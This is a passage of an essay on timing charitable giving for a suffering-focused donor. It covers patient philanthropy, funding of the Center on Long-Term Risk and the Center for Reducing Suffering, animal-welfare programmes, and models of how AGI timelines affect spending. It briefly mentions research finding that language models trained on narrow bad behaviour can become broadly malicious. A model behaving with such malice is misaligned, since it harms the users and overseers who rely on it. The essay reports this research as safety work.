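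Trammell replies that the chance to invest on such good terms must end eventually. A government may be about to seize the money, or the world may run out of projects worth investing in. If the end of the world is the only limit, the best policy is to give everything away on the last day. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he also said that once a fund is large enough, extra money does so much less good that further growth isn't worth the wait. A commenter on Plant's post doubted that there was a paradox, arguing that economic growth raises the cost of doing good at roughly the same rate as it raises investment returns.

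A donor who thinks AGI will make money useless may have only a few years left to give usefully. That deadline removes the paradox, but she still has to decide when to give without knowing the date.

Plant has another version that is harder to answer. It concerns donors who care only about people who exist when they make the decision. Suppose one of them decides in 2017 to invest until 2067, when the money will have doubled and many of the same people will still be alive. But in 2067 there are new people, and by the same reasoning he should wait another fifty years. If he keeps doing this, the money eventually goes to people who didn't matter to him in 2017. He could bind himself to spend it in 2067, but he knows he will regret this when the time comes.

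Most suffering-focused views count future agony as fully as present agony, so this version doesn't apply to them. It may apply to the $40,000 that Tomasik's compromise reserves for present suffering. A donor who holds that money back for ten years to help more of "those suffering now" will find different people and animals suffering in 2036, and will have an equally good reason to wait until 2046. If she wants to help those suffering at present, she needs to set a payment date and keep to it.

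### Bouchard's two objections

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, begins with what the recipients would want. If a donor gives poor people $10 billion and they invest it at 7 percent, they will have $8.68 trillion in a hundred years. If a foundation invests the money for them instead, they end up with the same amount but can't use any of it until then. If they would rather spend the money on food and medicine straight away, presumably spending it helps them more.

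Trammell answered in the comments that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, and that this means being more patient than the recipients themselves. A commenter called groundsloth added that the people most in need a century from now don't exist yet, and that money given to their ancestors will mostly be spent on other things before it reaches them. David T, another commenter, thought this ignored the good the money does along the way, including for the first generation. Trials of cash transfers suggested that a durable metal roof earns a poor family at least 19 percent a year.

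The argument hardly applies to the imaginary donor, whichever side is right about poor people, because neither hens nor beings who might suffer in the distant future can invest a grant. Jason, a third commenter, made this point with the example of a donor who rescues dogs from shelters. The dogs have no preference about investment, and he knew of no reason to expect the cost of rescuing them to rise nearly as fast as shares.

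Bouchard's second argument compares the cost of saving a life now and later. At no more than $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves at least 1,818,000 lives today. If in a hundred years the poorest countries are as rich as the United States is now, and saving a life there costs $7.5 million, the $8.68 trillion would save only 1,157,000 lives, 36 percent fewer.

In Trammell's terms, Bouchard assumes that c is greater than r. A rise from $5,500 to $7.5 million over a century is about 7.5 percent a year, just above the 7 percent return. Bouchard admits that the comparison is very sensitive to how fast poor countries grow. Trammell's theory also implies only that some later date is probably better than now, so giving now could still beat waiting exactly a hundred years. But the objection shows that a high return is not enough to justify waiting without an estimate of c, and nobody has a good estimate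 for s-risk work.

Bouchard is more persuasive later in the comments, in response to Jason's example of a supporter of gay rights in 1900 who saves money until society is ready for change. Bouchard answered that if later campaigns depend on earlier ones, someone has to pay for the earlier ones, and a donor who waits only leaves that to others. This argument applies well to s-risk research, which so few others will fund. Jason replied that early money can also be wasted. A donor with $1 million might start a field that collapses when the money runs out. If she instead invested the money for fifty years at 7 percent, she would have $29 million and could support the field until it attracted other funders. This would be a good reason to save if she had fifty years, but given uncertain AI timelines, she may not.

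Bouchard also thinks there is about a 100 percent chance that governments will ban patient foundations if the foundations become rich enough. The history of the waqf, a kind of Islamic charitable trust, gives this some support. Trammell said that waqfs came to own somewhere between a tenth and a third of the economy in places such as Egypt and the Ottoman Empire, and that many eventually lost their property to the state. Donor-advised funds face a milder threat: in 2021 two US senators introduced a bill to make them pay out sooner. Over ten years, such a law would be more likely to make the imaginary donor give sooner than to wipe out her savings.

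### If AGI is near

Baumann recognised that his argument depended on when transformative AI arrived. If it came soon, he wrote, the present would be a unique window for reducing s-risks, and investing would arguably not make much sense.

Suppose a dollar spent in the last ten years before a danger arrives does three times as much good as one spent earlier. (The figure is invented, but the pattern is Baumann's.) If the danger is forty years away, a donor can invest for thirty years at a certainty equivalent of 4.7 percent, which quadruples the fund. After allowing for a 2 percent yearly risk of loss, each dollar saved does about 6.5 times as much good as a dollar spent now. If the danger is ten years away, the more valuable decade has already started. A dollar spent now gets the threefold benefit, and waiting can add only ordinary returns while leaving less time to use the money.

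Short timelines also weaken Baumann's claim that s-risks come later than extinction risks. Advanced AI could bring both within a few years, or let someone lock in bad values long before the suffering begins. Waiting to learn more becomes less attractive, because research takes time and some of it has to be done in sequence. His point about neglect and his warning about risky assets don't depend on AGI being distant, and both favour giving now.

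The judgement that good projects were lacking was about 2020, and a close deadline wouldn't create projects that didn't exist. The donor's influence also doesn't have to end when AGI arrives. Baumann noted that much depends on how quickly civilisation settles into a stable state afterwards, and on whether money can still affect the outcome.

If the imaginary donor thinks AGI is several decades away, Baumann's essay implies that she should invest most of the $100,000 in shares and spend some of it on growing the movement and its research. If she thinks AGI will probably arrive within ten years, his exception applies, and she should give most of the money soon, provided she can find s-risk work worth funding.

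## Paying for s-risk research and researchers now

Baumann's exception for short timelines helps only a donor who can find s-risk work worth paying for. In practice that mostly means funding two charities, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in London and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which Baumann founded with the writer Magnus Vinding. Both publish their plans when they ask for money, so a donor can tell fairly precisely what $100,000 would buy and how soon the charity would spend it.

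### What the two charities would do with more money

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies how to keep powerful AI systems from malicious behaviour and destructive conflict. One of its two research streams studies why language models sometimes become broadly malicious after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The other studies safe Pareto improvements, changes to how AIs bargain that leave every side at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR asked for $400,000 towards its 2026 budget. It wanted to hire one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, pay for computing, and keep twelve months of spending in reserve.

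Some of this hiring has happened. A new empirical researcher started in June 2026, and by November the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page listed nine staff, including a research community manager, and four affiliates. It is harder to tell how short of money CLR was. In May 2026 the counter on its donation page, *CLR Fundraiser 2025* (2025), showed $20,012, or 5 percent of the target. But the counter may miss gifts made through other platforms, and CLR also has institutional funders, including Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to its *Transparency* page.

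The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is smaller and depends entirely on individual donors. It publishes books and essays on suffering-focused ethics and s-risks, and runs an introductory fellowship. In the first ten months of 2024 it spent about £90,000, 99 percent of it on salaries and test tasks for job applicants (CRS, *2024 Financial Report*). In late 2025 it expected its yearly budget to rise from around $125,000 to at least $200,000. It had $75,000 in reserve and wanted at least $150,000 more to give it a year's security (CRS, 2025). According to *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), $100,000 would let it keep its key staff, while $200,000 would support the equivalent of three full-time people and a larger fellowship.

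One reader asked how seven people could live on a budget that would be one person's salary at some organisations. A co-founder replied that many of the seven were part-time, making about five full-time staff in total, that pay was modest, and that he didn't need a regular salary himself. A year later, the Center for Reducing Suffering put its size at about three full-time staff. Alongside its *Essay contest* on space expansion, it was now trying to raise $100,000, the same amount the imaginary donor has, by March 2027. The money would pay for one or two researchers to look for ways to reduce s-risks through the governance of AI or space.

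CRS also told donors in 2025 that money beyond its target would still be valuable but "may be deployed at a later stage". A donor who gives more than CRS can use next year is therefore still saving the excess, but in the charity's bank account instead of her own fund. It will probably earn less there, and she can't redirect it if a better opportunity comes up.

Ordinary reserves, by contrast, can do good well before anyone spends them. The last dollars of a twelve-month reserve may sit unspent for most of a year, but they let a charity offer a researcher a reasonably secure job. Without them, it may lose the researcher.

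### Why this spending is partly investment

The *Strategic Plan* of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) describes the charity's goal as building capacity over long timescales, so that future suffering reducers will be better placed to act. According to a footnote, patient philanthropy inspired this strategy. CRS spends donations promptly, but on things it hopes will be useful later: knowledge, a stable community and contacts with people in influential positions.

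Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped run a training programme for young researchers, made the general argument in 2020. He was answering longtermists (people who give priority to improving the long-term future) who expected no decisive moment soon and had concluded from Trammell's work that they should save. He thought this didn't follow, because although a grant looks like money gone to an individual donor, most grants pay for research, training, books and new members, all of which should bring the community more money and people later. He believed that over the previous twenty years longtermism had built up its resources far faster than the stock market grew. Whether to give now therefore depends on whether the best unfunded projects are still good investments, which donors can't work out just from when they expect the decisive moment to come.

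Patient donors might even have more reason to spend now than donors who expect a crisis soon. If a campaign for better voting systems would repay its cost tenfold in twenty years, a return of about 12 percent a year, a donor who expects no crisis this century can wait for it. A donor who expects a crisis in fifteen years can't, and may want cash at hand when the crisis comes. Cotton-Barratt leaned towards giving now for both kinds of donor and was slightly more sympathetic to saving in the second case, but he called neither judgement robust.

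A commenter raised the objection that MacAskill makes about cash transfers, which is that the gains soon spread to people who don't share the donor's aims. Recruits are a better investment only if they, and the resources they later control, keep serving those aims. Cotton-Barratt agreed and added that the people who end up in control must also use the resources about as wisely as the donor's future self would, and that this could be hard to achieve. Savings in a fund have to meet the same condition, since someone will eventually have to spend them.

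The summer research fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gives some idea of how often this works. Its main purpose is to help fellows develop their careers, according to CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship* page. Of the 57 fellows CLR lists from 2020 to 2025, three were on its staff in November 2026 and two more were affiliates. That is under a tenth, but the three on staff hold the most senior jobs, which CLR might have had trouble filling without the fellowship. Tristan Cook is managing director, Anthony DiGiovanni leads the work on safe Pareto improvements, and Niels Warncke has led the empirical research.

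Many of the others went elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) counted it as an achievement that former fellows had joined groups such as Redwood Research, Rethink Priorities and Longview Philanthropy. This is an achievement from a general longtermist's perspective, but a suffering-focused donor should value it less, because most of the work these people now do isn't about s-risks. Some of them may still bring their concern about s-risks to their new jobs.

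The same thing can happen with leaders. Mia Taylor, a fellow in 2022, became CLR's interim research director in early 2025 and left after six months for Forethought, which studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) attributed her decision largely to ethical differences, as she does not hold suffering-focused views. She now sits on CLR's board, but CLR still had to replace its research director within a year of losing its executive director.

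Ideas also spread beyond the donor's control, which is mostly welcome here. CLR researchers worked on the original paper about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad behavior can make it broadly malicious. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others followed it up with more research than CLR could have paid for itself. The companies might have found the problem without CLR, and they study it for their own reasons, so only part of the follow-up research counts as a return on CLR's spending.

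The favourable record Cotton-Barratt describes is that of longtermism as a whole, and he was writing before FTX collapsed. The s-risk field has done less well. CLR has grown since 2014, when it spent only $28,422, but in 2023 a funding shortfall forced it to cut its budget well below the previous year's. A donor can reasonably hope that money spent on this field will bring in more people and money, but she has no good reason to expect it to beat shares by a wide margin.

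### The haste consideration

An older argument holds that recruiting early beats almost anything else. In a post for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, M. Wage called it the haste consideration: if you persuade one person to become as committed and effective an altruist as you are, you have done as much good as you would in a whole lifetime of altruism. Tomasik restates this as a rate of return. If it takes N years to produce another person like yourself, the yearly return r satisfies

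(1 + r)^N = 2.

With N = 2, r is 41 percent, so a year of work now would be worth 41 percent more than a year of work next year. Investors can't reasonably expect shares to return that much in a year.

But no movement grows like this for long. Tomasik applies this reasoning to activists in the 1970s. If their movement was growing by 50 percent a year, one person's work in 1975 was worth that of 58 people in 1985 and nearly 192,000 in 2005. That might be true of someone like Peter Singer, who helped found the modern animal movement, but hardly of anyone else. Tomasik presumes that even without Singer, the movement would have emerged in some form, perhaps a few years later.

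He thinks growth is more likely to be logistic, meaning that it starts out looking exponential and then levels off. He illustrates this with a series of numbers for wealth, which can equally well stand for the number of people working on s-risks each year:

1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46, and then 50 in each of the last fifteen years.

Over the 23 years, this makes 884 person-years of work. Suppose a donor pays for a second researcher in the first year, which moves all of the field's later growth forward by a year. The field then starts with 2 researchers, reaches 50 a year earlier, and does 933 person-years of work in total. The donor seems to have roughly doubled the field for the first few years, but over the whole period she has increased the total work by 5.5 percent.

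This assumes that the field levels off at 50 whatever she does. Tomasik thinks even that may be generous, since most movements eventually shrink, and an early start may only bring forward the peak. But early work can also determine how high the plateau is, or whether there is one. He writes that if nobody argues for the interests of wild animals, society may never come to care about them, and may spread wildlife through space instead. A head start that changes the outcome this way is worth far more than 5.5 percent.

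AGI could restore the case for acting early even if the plateau is fixed. If AGI locks in the values of whoever has influence at the time, later work hardly matters, and the long plateau that made the head start look small no longer counts. Tomasik supposes that influence depends on how much support a movement has when AGI arrives. For research, the total work done by then may be a better measure, because findings accumulate. The table applies both measures to his series.

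| AGI arrives in year | People in the field, without and with the head start | Gain | Person-years of work by then, without and with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 and 14 | 100% | 14 and 27 | 93% |
| 6 | 24 and 36 | 50% | 52 and 87 | 67% |
| 8 | 46 and 50 | 9% | 134 and 183 | 37% |
| 12 | 50 and 50 | 0% | 334 and 383 | 15% |

The field loses a lot by starting a year late if AGI arrives while it is still growing fast. If AGI arrives after the field's growth has levelled off, a year's delay makes no difference to a movement that needs only a large number of people, but a research field still loses something.

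It is unclear where the s-risk field is on such a curve. CLR began in 2013, and the two charities now have the equivalent of about a dozen staff between them. The field could be about to grow steeply, or it could already be close to the largest it will ever be. If it is close to its limit, a new recruit won't bring in many others, and the donor is only paying for research. That research is still worth funding if AGI is near and almost nobody else will pay for it, but the reason to fund it is then that it is neglected, rather than that the field's growth will compound.

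Tomasik also discusses a trade proposed by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares would very likely have taken $10 million immediately over $20 million in five years, which implies a discount rate of about 15 percent a year, or 10 percent after subtracting what shares might earn. Tomasik resists applying such a rate to altruism in general. At 10 percent, a dollar would become 17 times less useful over thirty years, which he finds implausible because new causes keep appearing as old ones become well funded. He also doesn't accept that more funding later is in itself a reason to give now. If $20 million is coming to a field anyway, adding $1 million today is much like having $21 million later, unless the early million affects how much money arrives or how people use it.

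A donor committed to s-risks has fewer new causes to turn to than Tomasik's general altruist, so a high rate suits her better. She also has reason to think early money shapes the field, since former fellows now hold CLR's most senior jobs.

He favors patience mainly because there is so much to learn. After years of study, his estimates of how much good different projects do still change by factors of 3, 10 or 100, and sometimes a project that looked helpful turns out to be harmful. But waiting helps only if somebody does the research in the meantime, and in the s-risk field CLR and CRS do most of it. CLR's conceptual work includes studying when an attempt to reduce s-risks is likely to backfire and which signs would show that it is safe to go ahead.

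### How much the field can absorb

The two charities together sought about $600,000 for 2026. The imaginary donor could provide a sixth of that. Someone with $10 million could provide the full amount every year for more than sixteen years, and to spend the money sooner would have to start new organisations or fund ones in related fields. Forethought alone asked for $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), and thought a lack of funds might stop it from hiring as many good candidates as it should. Some of its concerns, such as space governance and the rights of digital minds, overlap with s-risks, but it doesn't prioritise suffering.

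Shortages of money and of people have each held the field back at different times. *CLR Fundraiser 2022* (2022) reports that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held calls or meetings that year with more than 150 people interested in contributing to s-risk reduction. The next year CLR had to cut its budget. More recently, in an undated forum comment, CLR called talent and funding "both important constraints" and said that giving around $100,000 a year could have a large impact.

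Trained supervisors are probably scarcer than applicants. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) received a record number of applications for its 2025 fellowship but deliberately took only four people, to maintain the quality of mentoring and its hiring standard. It took eight in 2026. CRS also limits the size of its fellowship groups. CLR reported in its *Summer Update 2026* that its "very limited capacity" was holding back progress on safe Pareto improvements. In response, it ran a four-week online course with readings, exercises and office hours, which it also used to assess possible recruits. DiGiovanni, who leads the research, held the office hours, so the training took time away from the research it was meant to speed up.

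The careers of CLR's senior staff show how long this takes. Warncke was a fellow in 2024 and was leading the empirical research by the end of 2025. Cook was a fellow in 2021 and took over as managing director in 2025. If AGI arrives in 2032, someone who starts in 2027 has time to follow either path, and someone who starts in 2031 doesn't. A donor who releases her savings in 2031 can pay that person more, but she can't buy the missing years. (MacAskill expects AI to do much of this work by then, which would change the sum.)

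Building contacts inside AI companies also takes time. CLR hopes to persuade companies to adopt its bargaining proposals, and it held a workshop on them in February 2026. The outside participants said that much of the conceptual groundwork was still missing. CLR published a new research agenda in April and is now working through it. More money would let more people do this work, but some steps depend on earlier ones.

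So the field should limit how fast it grows. A charity that hired quickly to use up a large gift might take on people who don't share its aims, or push proposals before anyone had checked whether they could backfire. It would also need the same money again the following year. If a researcher's salary runs out after twelve months, most of the benefit of their training goes elsewhere, and CLR's shortfall in 2023 suggests that this is a real danger. Spreading a gift over two or three years costs the donor very little, and $50,000 held back for a year at 5 percent would earn her $2,500. The charity needs to know about the later payments in advance so that it can hire someone for longer.

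By this reasoning, the imaginary donor should commit her s-risk money now, even if she pays it out over two or three years. After asking how much other donors have already promised, she could offer to pay for one of the researchers CRS wants to hire, and give the rest to CLR as it finds people. If both charities already had as much as they could use well, she would do better to keep the remainder in her own fund than to add it to their reserves.

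## Relieving present suffering when AGI may be near

Training an s-risk researcher takes years, and a donor who funds the research late can't make up that time. Relieving present suffering can seem even more urgent, because hens are in cages and patients are in pain while the money sits in a fund. People who argue this way often conflate three claims, only two of which are reasons to give sooner.

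### What waiting costs

One argument for giving now is that nobody can undo the suffering that happens during the wait, but nobody can undo later suffering either. Suppose $1,000 spares hens 5,000 days in cages whenever the donor spends it. If she waits until 2036, hens alive today endure 5,000 days that the money could have prevented, and if she spends it now, hens in 2036 do. The loss is permanent and the same size either way. Her $1,000 could have prevented only 5,000 days of all the suffering during the ten-year wait, because she can spend it only once.

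Another claim is that some harms grow when nobody deals with them. An infection that cheap antibiotics would clear today may need surgery in a month. Harmful industries can grow too. A contributor to the forum discussion *Cage-free in the US* explains that much of Africa's egg farming is not yet industrial and that companies elsewhere want to export their cages there, so campaigners are trying to persuade companies in Africa to stay cage-free. Keeping cages out is presumably cheaper than removing them after farmers have paid for them.

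Relief can bring further benefits. A child who recovers from an illness can go back to school and earn more later. Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League* (2025), a review of a charity that campaigns for farmed chickens, describes a "ratchet effect" in which politicians find it easier to pass strict laws after companies adopt higher standards, because there is a smaller gap to close.

Some harms grow over time, and some benefits lead to further benefits. Because these effects compound, money given early can do more than the same sum given later. Other suffering adds up at a constant rate. Keeping 1,000 hens in cages for ten years causes 10,000 hen-years of confinement, compared with about 13,800 if their number grows by 7 percent a year. A donor loses by waiting to address a growing harm only if money given today would slow the growth, or if the cost of helping rises faster than her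 investments. If shrimp farming doubles by 2036, for example, a donor who waits will find twice as many shrimps to help, possibly at the same cost each.

### When now is the last chance to help

An impartial donor gives future agony the same weight as present agony. The sense that present suffering must come first probably comes from emergencies such as a child drowning in a pond, where helping now doesn't reduce the help available to others later. But a donor with a fixed sum can't spend the same money on both a patient today and one in the future.

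Urgency matters for an individual patient. Someone with ten years of pain ahead gains twice as much from a cure today as from the same cure in five years. But if, five years from now, another patient has ten years of pain ahead, curing that patient then prevents as much suffering as curing the first patient today.

A donor who saves until after AGI arrives may lose the chance to relieve the suffering she had in mind. Her savings might be worthless or unable to help by then, AI might have cured the disease she wanted to treat or made animal farming obsolete, or everyone might be dead. In any of these cases, she could have relieved that suffering only by giving before AGI arrived. This argument for giving now fails if the suffering continues and money can still relieve it. It is also weaker if AGI brings far worse suffering that her savings could help prevent.

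If a donor knew that AGI would arrive in exactly ten years, and the cost of relief stayed level, she could invest for nine years at 5 percent and then fund 55 percent more relief than she could today. Not knowing the date gives her a reason to give sooner. If each year there is a probability h that AGI arrives and ends her chance to help, waiting another year is better only if 1.05 × (1 − h) > 1, which requires h to be below about 5 percent.

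### What present programmes cost and how soon they work

If the time left is short, the donor needs to know when a programme starts to help and how long it keeps helping, as well as its cost.

The Humane League persuades food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, then presses them to keep their promises. Animal Charity Evaluators estimates that the charity's work on existing pledges helps about 11 hens per dollar. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Animal Welfare Observatory* gives about eight for a Spanish charity's cage-free programme. The Humane League itself claims only two. *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns* explains that this figure counts only the immediate effect, while other evaluators multiply by years of suffering averted. Multiplying two hens by five or six years gives about 11, so much of the disagreement may be about duration.

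Companies have been slow to fulfil their cage-free pledges. More than 2,700 have made one, most with a 2025 deadline, according to Good Ventures' *Crunch time for cage-free* (2025). With seven months left, many were behind and Walmart had backtracked. The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) notes that most companies with overdue pledges had given themselves a full decade to meet them. Animal Charity Evaluators expects most of the benefits to come over the next 10 to 25 years. It warns that companies may go back on their pledges if egg prices rise or new managers take over, but considers this less likely where farmers have rebuilt their barns.

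How long a cage-free pledge stays relevant is largely guesswork. In *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, Saulius Šimčikas estimated the share of hens living cage-free each year with and without a campaign. He multiplied each year's difference by the probability that the pledges still mattered, then added up the results. His assumptions gave a median of 37 years of relevance. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and Ben West (2025) replaced those assumptions with a 10 percent yearly chance that a pledge becomes obsolete, mainly because of AI, and the median fell to nine years. A campaign loses proportionally less value than this if it only brings forward a change that would have come anyway, because most of its benefits then arrive early.

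Shrimp stunning works much sooner. The Shrimp Welfare Project gives producers machines that stun shrimps electrically before slaughter, replacing suffocation or an ice slurry. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project* (2025) estimates that each dollar spares more than 10,000 shrimps a worse death. The charity's current figure, in *(Shr)Impact* (2026), is 1,400 shrimps per dollar per year, so reaching 10,000 would take about seven years. By 2026, the charity had signed 37 agreements and installed 22 stunners, enough for about 4.1 billion shrimps a year. Producers have promised to stun that many, but the charity is still building the system to check how many they actually stun.

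Vasco Grilo, commenting on Lizka and West's review, calculated how much a short deadline would matter. He assumed that it would take a year to get from a donation to a signed agreement and about seven more months to get the machine running, and he counted benefits up to ten years after the agreement takes effect. On these assumptions, a donor who ignores everything more than ten years away keeps 84 percent of the value, and a donor with a five-year cutoff keeps 34 percent.

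The number of animals helped is a poor guide to how much suffering is averted, because a stunner improves a shrimp's last minutes while a cage-free barn improves most of a hen's life. Animal Charity Evaluators converts both into "suffering-adjusted days", each roughly one day of intense pain for one animal. By that measure, a dollar averts 48 days through stunning and 88 through cage-free work. The cage-free estimate ranges from 17 to 351, so stunning could easily avert more per dollar.

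The order also depends on how bad the donor thinks extreme pain is. In Šimčikas's comparison of Anima International's Polish campaigns, cage-free work does about twice as much good per dollar as work for meat chickens when he uses a version of suffering-adjusted days. When he gives brief, intense pain much more weight, work for meat chickens does about twelve times as much good per dollar as cage-free work. A donor concerned mainly with the worst suffering has reason to prefer the second measure, which would probably also raise the estimated value of stunning.

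The Shrimp Welfare Project also runs a programme that appears more cost-effective. It removes sludge from ponds in India if farmers agree to keep fewer shrimps in them. Animal Charity Evaluators estimates that each dollar helps over 1,000 shrimps and averts 729 suffering-adjusted days. The effects begin during the shrimps' lives, and the charity has to return about every three years. However, only a few weak studies support the method, and the improvement might come from the lower crowding rather than the sludge removal. This evidence is too weak to justify rating the programme eight times as cost-effective as cage-free work.

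Oral morphine relieves severe pain within about an hour and wears off after a few hours. In 2017 Felicia Knaul, who co-chaired a *Lancet* commission on pain relief, told HealthDay (*Around the World, Too Little Relief for Pain*) that closing the global gap in access would cost $145 million a year if poorer countries paid the same price as rich ones. She put the cost for children in low-income countries alone at $1 million a year. The gap is still wide. *End of Life in Italy* (2025) includes a table, attributed to the World Health Organization, showing that opioids are generally available in public primary care in 86 percent of high-income countries and 13 percent of low-income ones.

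A donation of $100,000 probably couldn't end a tenth of the children's untreated pain for a year, although those prices suggest it could, because the cost of the drug is only part of the problem. According to *Towards opioid access without excess* (2025), drug companies limit morphine production because profits are low and legal risks high. Clinics also need permission to hold the drug and staff who know how to prescribe it. A donor can get quick results where a charity already has the permission and staff. Changing the law or training nurses takes longer but has more lasting benefits.

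Many other ways of helping animals are too slow for a donor who expects AGI within a few years. Hazo (2025) notes in *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* that American beef cows are slaughtered at 18 to 22 months old, so people who give up beef today may not reduce the number of cows for almost two years. Cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, would take far longer to replace much of the meat sold today. A commenter who works on corporate pledges thought the pledges could take effect faster than Hazo suggested, since many companies phase in the change from the start and some newer pledges in Asia have earlier milestones.

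Short timelines make slow programmes less valuable without making fast ones more valuable. West thought at first that delaying the construction of a farm might become more valuable if farming had only ten years left. Grilo answered that a five-year delay prevents five years of farming whether the industry ends in ten years or twenty. West's underlying point was that the end date can change which programme ranks higher. Helping five animals a year for ten years is better than helping four a year indefinitely if farming ends in ten years (50 against 40), but worse if it ends in twenty (50 against 80).

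### Tristan Cook's fast and slow interventions

In 2022, Tristan Cook of the Center on Long-Term Risk modeled this trade-off for donors who support global health or animal welfare in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*. He divides what they can fund into "fast" interventions, which help at once and then stop, and "slow" ones, which help in the first year and for many years after. Pain medicine is fast, as is paying people to eat fewer animal products if they return to their old diet afterwards, while education and animal welfare laws are slow.

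He thinks most of the best interventions are slow, but they are unlikely to also be the best when judged on their first year alone. A donor who knew that AGI was one year away and would end the benefits of slow interventions should therefore spend everything on fast ones. If she is only 50 percent sure, she should still spend more on fast ones than if she were 10 percent sure.

The model tracks the donor's money, M, which earns a real return r. At each moment she spends x_F on fast interventions and x_S on slow ones:

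dM/dt = r × M − x_F − x_S

B is the stock of slow interventions that are still doing good. Spending adds to it, and it wears off at a yearly rate λ:

dB/dt = c_S × x_S^α_S − λ × B

The constant c_S sets how much good slow spending does. When α_S is below 1, returns diminish, so doubling the spending in one year does less than twice as much good. Cook then looks for the spending plan that achieves the most good, U, before AGI:

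U = ∫ [(c_F × x_F)^α_F + B] × P(no AGI by t) dt

The probability in this formula cuts off all benefits when AGI arrives, on the assumption that people will then be either dead or living in abundance. Cook also allows for a one-year warning, which lets the donor spend all her remaining money on fast interventions. If w is the chance of getting one, he adds this term inside the integral:

w × M^α_F × P(AGI arrives at t)

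Finally, he multiplies everything by e^(−kt), where k is a discount rate for other risks, such as a different catastrophe or a shortage of good projects.

In his first example, there is a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2040 and a 75 percent chance by 2061. The best fast intervention does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much over the long run if AGI never comes. Money grows at 5 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent, returns diminish equally for both kinds of intervention, and there is a 50 percent chance of a warning. Under these assumptions, the best plan funds both fast and slow interventions. His second example changes only the forecast, to 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2040, and the best plan shifts towards fast interventions.

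Cook offers the model as an illustration and warns that it is fragile and sensitive to its inputs. He fits the AGI forecast into a limited period, which produces an artificial jump in the probabilities, and he calls his treatment of the discount rate slapdash. He also assumes that opportunities to do good stay constant, which leaves out growing harms, one of the better reasons to give early. In the model, even slow interventions start helping as soon as the donor pays for them, unlike many real reforms.

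### A hand calculation

A simplified version of the first example makes the trade-off easier to see. Let a dollar of fast relief do 5 units of good, once. Let a dollar of slow reform do 1 unit in the first year and 5 percent less in each year after that, which adds up to 20 units. Now suppose that AGI has the same probability h of arriving each year and ends the benefits when it does. The slow reform is then worth

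1 + 0.95(1 − h) + [0.95(1 − h)]² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95(1 − h)).

It equals 5 when 0.95(1 − h) = 0.8, so fast relief is better if h, the annual chance of AGI, exceeds about 16 percent. A 16 percent annual chance means AGI is as likely as not within about four years. The calculation leaves out investment returns, diminishing returns, the warning and Cook's 3 percent discount rate.

The calculation also assumes that the reform takes effect immediately. If it has no effect for the first five years, its value is multiplied by a further (1 − h)^5, as the last column of the table shows.

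| Yearly chance of AGI | Years until an even chance of AGI | Fast relief | Slow reform, starting at once | Slow reform, starting after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 13.5 | 5 | 10.3 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 5 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| 15% | 4.3 | 5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 5 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

If a reform takes five years to begin, fast relief becomes better when h is only about 8 percent, and if it takes ten years, about 6 percent. At the 10 percent rate that Lizka and West use, fast relief beats a reform that takes five years to begin, but not one that begins immediately. So a donor with short timelines should care more about when a reform starts than about whether it lasts for decades. Cook's two categories don't separate reforms by when they start. A shrimp stunner counts as slow because it helps for years, but it begins soon enough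 to keep most of its value on fairly short timelines. A new ten-year cage-free pledge may not begin soon enough, although pressing a company to honour an overdue pledge could work much faster.

The thresholds depend heavily on the 5 units, which Cook chose for illustration. If fast relief did 10 units of good, it would overtake an immediate reform when the yearly probability of AGI was about 5 percent. If it did 2, that probability would need to be about 47 percent.

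Cook's two forecasts correspond to roughly 4 and 8 percent a year, counting from 2022. By the hand calculation, slow reform does more good than fast relief in both cases, but his model still allocates some money to fast relief because of diminishing returns. Once a large funder has used up the best reforms, its next dollar does more good elsewhere. The imaginary donor's budget is too small to exhaust them, so she has no reason to copy the split.

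### Waiting for a warning

If the donor expected a reliable warning, she could keep her money invested and spend it on fast relief when the warning came. An even chance of a year's notice would raise the threshold for giving at once from about 5 percent a year to about 9 percent, assuming relief bought in the final year does as much good as relief bought today.

That may be hard to arrange. On Grilo's figures, a donation takes about nineteen months to become a working stunner, so a year's notice would be too short. Large funders would also run into diminishing returns. If the good done in a year is the square root of the money spent, 100 units of money do 10 units of good if spent in one year, but 20 if spread evenly over four. Cook suggests setting up in advance the organisations that could spend money quickly. A commenter on his post wondered about buying cheaper mosquito nets that last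 only a year, or HIV treatment that would be worth funding for a year but not for a lifetime.

Another commenter, Jackson Wagner, found the idea close to parody. He argued that someone who becomes convinced AGI is imminent should try to influence it rather than rush out short-lived relief. This is a good objection for most of a donor's money, but it has less force against someone who, like Tomasik, reserves a share for present suffering regardless of the far-future case, or who thinks she can't do anything useful about AI. Cook replied that even a small chance of such a situation was worth thinking about, given how much money donors have set aside for these causes. In a February 2025 comment on *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, Cook guessed that money would probably not be useful after superintelligence and that it made sense to donate more aggressively.

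### If reforms outlast AGI

Cook assumes that AGI ends the benefits of every reform. Suppose instead there is a chance q that a reform goes on helping just as it would have without AGI. Its expected value is then

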